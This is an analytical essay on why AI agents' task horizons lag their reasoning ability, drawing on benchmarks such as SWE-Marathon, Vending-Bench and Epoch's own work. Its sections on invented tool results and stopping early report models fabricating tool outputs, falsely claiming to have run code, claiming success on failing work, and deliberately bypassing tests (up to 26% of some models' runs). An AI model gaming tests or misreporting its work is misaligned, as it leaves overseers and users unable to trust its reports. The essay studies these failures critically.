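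GPT-6 Astra appears to be well above this trend. Researchers ran it on 37 of the 43 benchmarks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them, so those ten were too easy to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer benchmarks gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. They believe the true horizon is between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. But Astra might well solve some tasks that long, in which case the assumption makes the estimate too low.

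Astra's uneven scores suggest that it may have trouble backtracking without written reasoning. It scored 100% on questions that require following a chain of up to ten lookups, up from 63% for GPT-5.5, and 77% on competition mathematics, up from 39%. But it scored only 31% on sudoku, up from 25%, and 15% on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic, up from 3%. People often solve such puzzles by trying a number, reaching a contradiction and going back, which is hard to do without writing anything down. This explanation doesn't fit every case, though, because Astra improved from 3% to 35% on another set of logic puzzles.

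Telling a model not to write out its reasoning changes how it answers but not its weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Some habits may work without visible text. Late in Countdown training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "too high" and just tried combinations until it found the right one. A model might similarly learn to rule out a bad approach before writing its first word. In Redwood's results, this would count as ability without reasoning, even though reasoning training had produced it.

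The test could also understate what reasoning models can do without written reasoning, because they rarely have to answer at once in training. And because most of the benchmarks consist of questions, the horizons are weak evidence about a model that can run a program and read the result. DeepSeek's V3.2 repaired almost as many real bugs with thinking turned off as with it on. To measure what reasoning training adds without written reasoning, researchers would have to test one model before and after that training, on tasks with tools, with no chain of thought either time.

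### Errors outside the chain of thought

One argument against a shared skill is that errors in actions are harder to undo than errors in reasoning. A model can ignore a wrong line in its chain of thought and start again, having wasted only a few tokens. But a wrong command can change files, accounts or other people's work, so the agent has to find out what it changed and put it back before trying another approach.

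The environment sometimes returns an error message, which makes it easier to recover from a mistake. This may be why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recover from mistakes without long reasoning. Agent training gives models practice with such messages, so it could teach recovery more directly than practice on mathematics.

When no message appears, the agent has to devise a test. In Countdown the target is part of the question, so checking an attempt takes one calculation. Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they tested struggled to judge their own solutions without something like a unit test or an answer-checking script. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function while using probes sparingly. Agents also tended to guess how an unfamiliar interface worked and read its documentation only after an error. Surge's training on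 software tasks improved this kind of checking.

*The Horizon Gap* describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer but more fundamental errors, which they are especially bad at correcting without outside help. If so, models could repair a smaller share of their errors as they improve, and better repair would contribute less to further growth in horizons.

Some errors can't be repaired. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of steps and notices every one, but a fifth of them are permanent. Even if it repairs all the others by backtracking, it completes a 100-step task 82% of the time and a 1,000-step task only 14% of the time. To do better, it has to check before acting, which is a different habit from noticing errors afterward.

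A fifth is far too high for most current work. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that most of its agents' actions were low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outsiders, could not be undone. Irreversible errors also have little effect on METR's horizons, because few of its tasks heavily penalise a single mistake. Those tasks therefore favour agents that act first and repair later, which may have shorter horizons in work where mistakes are permanent.

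## Agent failures that stronger reasoning does not repair

Careful checking would not fix some agent failures. The agent may lack a skill, such as reading a screen accurately, or something that skill can't replace, such as a record of its earlier work or a tool the task requires. Researchers can tell these apart by supplying the missing record or tool without training the model further. If the failure disappears, the model already had the skill; otherwise it needs training, and the kind of training that works is a clue to what was missing.

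### Reading screens and clicking accurately

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics, short programs and realistic software tasks. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate ordinary applications and websites. The gap was about 50-fold in March 2025, so the computer-use horizon was about two minutes when the software horizon was about 100 minutes.

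Computer use was improving about as fast as the other skills but was roughly two years behind. The 50-fold gap in task horizon equals 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at one doubling every four months. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR often could not fit a full curve. Instead it assumed a slope β of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated which horizon would produce the published score. Suppose an agent completes 40% of a set of tasks that each take a person two minutes. Then

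0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ 2) = ln(0.4 / 0.6)

and the horizon h is about 75 seconds. On METR's own suite, this shortcut came within a factor of two of the full method. The figure for OSWorld is less certain, because its task lengths come from recorded demonstrations, but an error of that kind is unlikely to explain a 50-fold gap.

The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a model knows which menu to open but clicks slightly to the left of it, thinking longer won't help. METR also blamed poor perception in its January 2026 note on the limitations of the time-horizon metric. But agents' horizons were also short on WebArena, where they could read the pages' underlying code instead of a picture, so clicking and perception can't have been the only problems.

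Scores on OSWorld have since risen quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38% for a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to operate graphical interfaces. Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, on a corrected version of the benchmark. People completed 72% of the original tasks. Most of these tasks take a person only a few minutes, so OSWorld can no longer measure the best agents' horizons.

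If the two-minute horizon had kept doubling every four to six months, it would be about 23 to 76 minutes in December 2026, but there is little direct evidence from late 2026. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes GPT-6 Astra as a generation ahead at using his computer. He normally runs his agent on Anthropic's models, so he had no obvious bias towards OpenAI, but this is one user's impression after a few days.

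Agent training on screens probably did much to close the gap, though developers have not published enough to separate its effect from that of better vision. Reasoning training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the leading models of early 2025 already had horizons of about an hour on reasoning benchmarks while they struggled with two-minute tasks on a screen.

Agents may now be about as limited at physical tasks as they were at screen tasks in early 2025. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

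### Thinking instead of acting

A model that has learned from mathematics to work everything out in advance may try to predict what a program will do instead of running it.

*The Danger of Overthinking*, a 2025 paper by Cuadron and colleagues, looked for this habit in 4,018 attempts to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. It describes three forms:

- planning at length without doing anything
- issuing several actions at once without waiting for the results
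- giving up because the model predicts failure, without testing the prediction

A language model scored each attempt for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of the environment. Attempts with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, and reasoning models scored higher than other models. Running a model several times and choosing the lowest-scoring attempt improved performance by almost 30% and cut the cost by 43% compared with a single attempt at high reasoning effort.

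Difficulty could explain part of the correlation, because a hard bug makes a model think longer and more likely to fail. But choosing between attempts at the same bug still helped, even though this holds difficulty constant. DeepSeek-R1 showed the second habit in METR's tests.

Agent training seems to reduce overthinking, as it did for Together AI's DeepSWE-Preview. More reasoning training could make overthinking worse unless it penalizes length. Even with both kinds of training, DeepSeek's V3.2 sometimes checked its work until it ran out of context.

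### Invented tool results

In reasoning training without tools, the model writes all the text after the problem. If it makes up a plausible output for a program, nothing contradicts it, and it still gets the reward if its final answer is correct. As an agent, the same model has to stop after a command and wait for the real output. R1 sometimes wrote a tool call in its chain of thought and then made up the result instead of waiting.

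The research lab Transluce found a related problem in April 2025, when it tested an early version of o3 without a tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its GPT models. A model that kept track of what it could do would have reported that it couldn't run code.

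A harness can prevent the simplest version of this failure by cutting off the model's output at the end of each command and inserting the real result. Agent training teaches the model to wait for that result, because an agent that acts on imagined file contents will usually fail the tests. Neither guarantees that the model will report its work honestly. If the reward depends only on hidden tests, a failed attempt earns the same reward whether or not the model ends it by writing "all checks pass". Late-2026 agents still report success on work that fails, even though they can see real tool outputs.

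### Losing track over long runs

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests whether a model can keep doing an easy task for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents forgot orders, misread delivery dates or got stuck in strange loops from which they rarely recovered.

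Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reason at length and o3-mini did, yet Claude ended with more than twice as much money on average. Missing memory does not seem to explain the collapses. The harness can show the model only its recent history, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when a run failed and when the context window filled up, and the agents had tools for taking notes. So at least in 2025, models lacked the skill of recovering from a confused state, and extra storage would not have given it to them.

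SWE-Marathon is a more recent study of long runs, with much harder tasks. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each of 20 tasks, for 1,300 runs with time limits of two to ten hours. Seven of the combinations used Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and the rest used coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

In many runs, the agent got stuck repeating itself. In one, it made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code's pass rate was 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition and 3.2% in those with the most. Repetition may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, since an agent that doesn't know how to continue will also repeat itself. The comparison also mixes easy and hard tasks.

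Runs that used more tokens did not pass more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs within each task by token use, 11.3% of those in the lowest fifth passed, compared with 8.3% in the highest. The model wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. Nearly all the rest came from the harness resending instructions and earlier outputs with each new request, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether longer reasoning would help.

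The same model behaves differently in different harnesses. GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens per run in Codex and 0.4 million in Terminus 2. Across all models, 32% of the tool calls in Terminus 2 exactly repeated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Terminus 2 accounted for 54% of the runs but 63 of the 83 audited timeouts (76%). Some of this difference comes from the models, because several of the weaker ones ran only in Terminus 2.

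When a conversation outgrows the context window, a harness can replace the older part with a summary. Terminus 2 did this in 71 scored runs, and none of them passed, while 8.9% of the other scored runs did. If summarized runs had the same chance of passing, all 71 would fail only about once in 750 times. The summaries may have lost details that the agent needed, which would be a memory problem. But runs become long enough to need a summary when the task is hard or the agent has already gone wrong, and such runs would mostly fail even with perfect memory. Rerunning some of the same tasks with a longer context window would help separate these explanations.

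Better harnesses can reduce waste, and agent training can help with what remains. Kimi K2.7 Code had a few more successes on SWE-Marathon after Surge AI trained it, which is weak evidence that some of the difficulty comes from how an agent works rather than how much it can remember.

### Stopping before the work is done

Desai and colleagues also classified why agents failed. They started with 746 failed runs from half of the benchmark, excluded crashes and unclear cases, and had GPT-5.5 read the records of the remaining 526.

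| Main reason for failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 165 | 31.4% |
| Cheating | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 21 | 4.0% |

The categories understate how often agents stopped early. Any sign of cheating put a run in the cheating category, whatever else went wrong, and a run that stopped early with broken code might be counted as either problem. GPT-5.5 in Codex stopped too early in 15% of its failures, the highest share of any combination.

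GPT-5.5 also found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures. This finding nearly restates the result, because almost any submission that fails hidden tests would have benefited from better tests beforehand. It also doesn't show that the agents could have written those tests.

Part of the timing problem is that the agents did not know their time limits. Like an engineer with an unknown deadline, they could not tell whether to spend another hour testing or submit what they had. Desai and colleagues mention another benchmark of long software tasks, FrontierSWE, that gives agents their time limits. Disclosing the limit on SWE-Marathon would show how many of the timeouts and early submissions come from poor pacing.

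*Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) tests whether an agent can keep building on its own work. Each of its 69 tasks takes one codebase through five to 15 engineering requests, such as adding a feature or moving to a newer version of a library. Each request starts from the code the agent has produced so far and is graded separately. Models often completed individual requests but rarely completed a whole task.

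That pattern alone doesn't prove that agents lose track, because small independent risks at each step can add up to the same pattern. Records of failed attempts reveal more about the cause. *Multi-step SWE* reports that failing agents often stopped early and claimed success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Kimi K2.7 Code had the same fault before Surge trained it further.

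An agent won't discover that an assumption is mistaken by reasoning further from it, though an agent that reasons better might question the assumption. Agent training reduced this fault in Surge's run, but the November results show that current agents still have it.

Some agents also cheat instead of doing the work. In SWE-Marathon, 26% of GPT-5.5's runs ended with a submission that deliberately bypassed the tests, as did 22% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but only 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. None of these submissions passed. All three models reason well, so something else must explain the large differences, probably what each developer's training rewarded or penalized. The harness also matters, since cheating accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex but 57% in Terminus 2.

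### Judgment without quick feedback

An agent that writes a faulty program can run it and see an error within seconds, but one that designs a poor experiment may get no sign that anything is wrong. METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks of this kind, which Newsroom America describes.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. METR did rate designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently, a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be something a researcher would use. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish, partly because people have to grade the results.

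In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The material probably comes from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) also used in its September pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Another of that evaluation's five tasks was a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where an agent can measure its progress with a clock.

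Unlike most tasks that agents fail, the philosophical task needs no long series of actions, so lack of practice with a terminal can't explain a poor result. The failure is one of judgment, which can reasonably be called a failure of reasoning. But reasoning training has no answer key for the quality of an argument. Developers could reward agreement with human ratings instead, though a model would then learn the raters' mistakes along with their judgment.

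In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, using tasks from five areas, including graphic design and planning research. They graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

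The scores were higher for clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than for open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Astra had the information and tools it needed, including the data and the settings, but it didn't check whether its own setup had caused the surprising result.

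Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake when Hong and colleagues asked it for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. Its chart was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one. Because the model had those examples, a complete lack of information can't explain the mistake, although an employee would also know which earlier charts colleagues had rejected and why.

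A follow-up three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models and found that none of the six models it evaluated met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve through self-review.

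Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. A contractor is a fairer comparison than an employee for judging skill, because contractors and models both lack an employee's knowledge of the organization. When models fall short only of the employee standard, better documentation might close some of the gap, but it would not stop a model from treating its own setup error as a discovery.

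### Would better reasoning fix these failures anyway?

Most of these failures are also reasoning failures in the ordinary sense of the word. An agent that thought clearly would notice that it had sent the same command 800 times, or suspect that a token limit had left 22% of its results blank. But more training on problems with known answers wouldn't necessarily teach it to do these things, because those problems are well posed and solving them never requires the model to doubt its own setup.

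Recent results don't show that the strongest models on mathematics have the fewest of these failures, which is what we would expect if reasoning training fixed them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. It scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The two models tied on Epoch's own work in October. Their successors have roughly equal scores on Epoch's overall capabilities index, but Hong found them 17 points apart on Epoch's work.

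These comparisons are weak evidence about training, since the companies differ in many other ways and Epoch tests only a few kinds of work. But they show that a general capability score is a poor guide to performance on open-ended work. Some kinds of drift may, however, respond to reasoning training. Thinking considerably raised DeepSeek V3.2's scores when it used less familiar tools, and it stopped errors in Qwen3 models' own history from hurting their later performance.

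Another reply is that the failures shrink as models improve, without any special training. Epoch had to remove a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates this step. The ratings for evaluation design also rose within a year. But nobody outside the companies knows whether these improvements happened without special training. Computer use also improved quickly, and OpenAI had said that it trained for that skill directly.

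Models also seem to improve more slowly on work without automatic checks than on benchmarks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. The slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon, which Naam charted, also suggests this. If general improvement removed these failures equally fast in all kinds of work, internal and benchmark horizons should have grown at similar rates.

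People other than the developer can fix some of these failures more easily than others. Anyone who can run a model, even without access to its weights, can write a harness that shows the agent its remaining time, blocks the tenth identical command in a row or keeps the list of requirements in a file. Teaching an agent to click accurately or not to rely too much on its own tests takes further training, and developers don't yet have a reward for judging the value of a research idea that is reliable and easy to produce. A developer who withholds agent training from a strong reasoner therefore can't count on missing memory or information to limit what others can make it do, though missing skills will limit them for longer.
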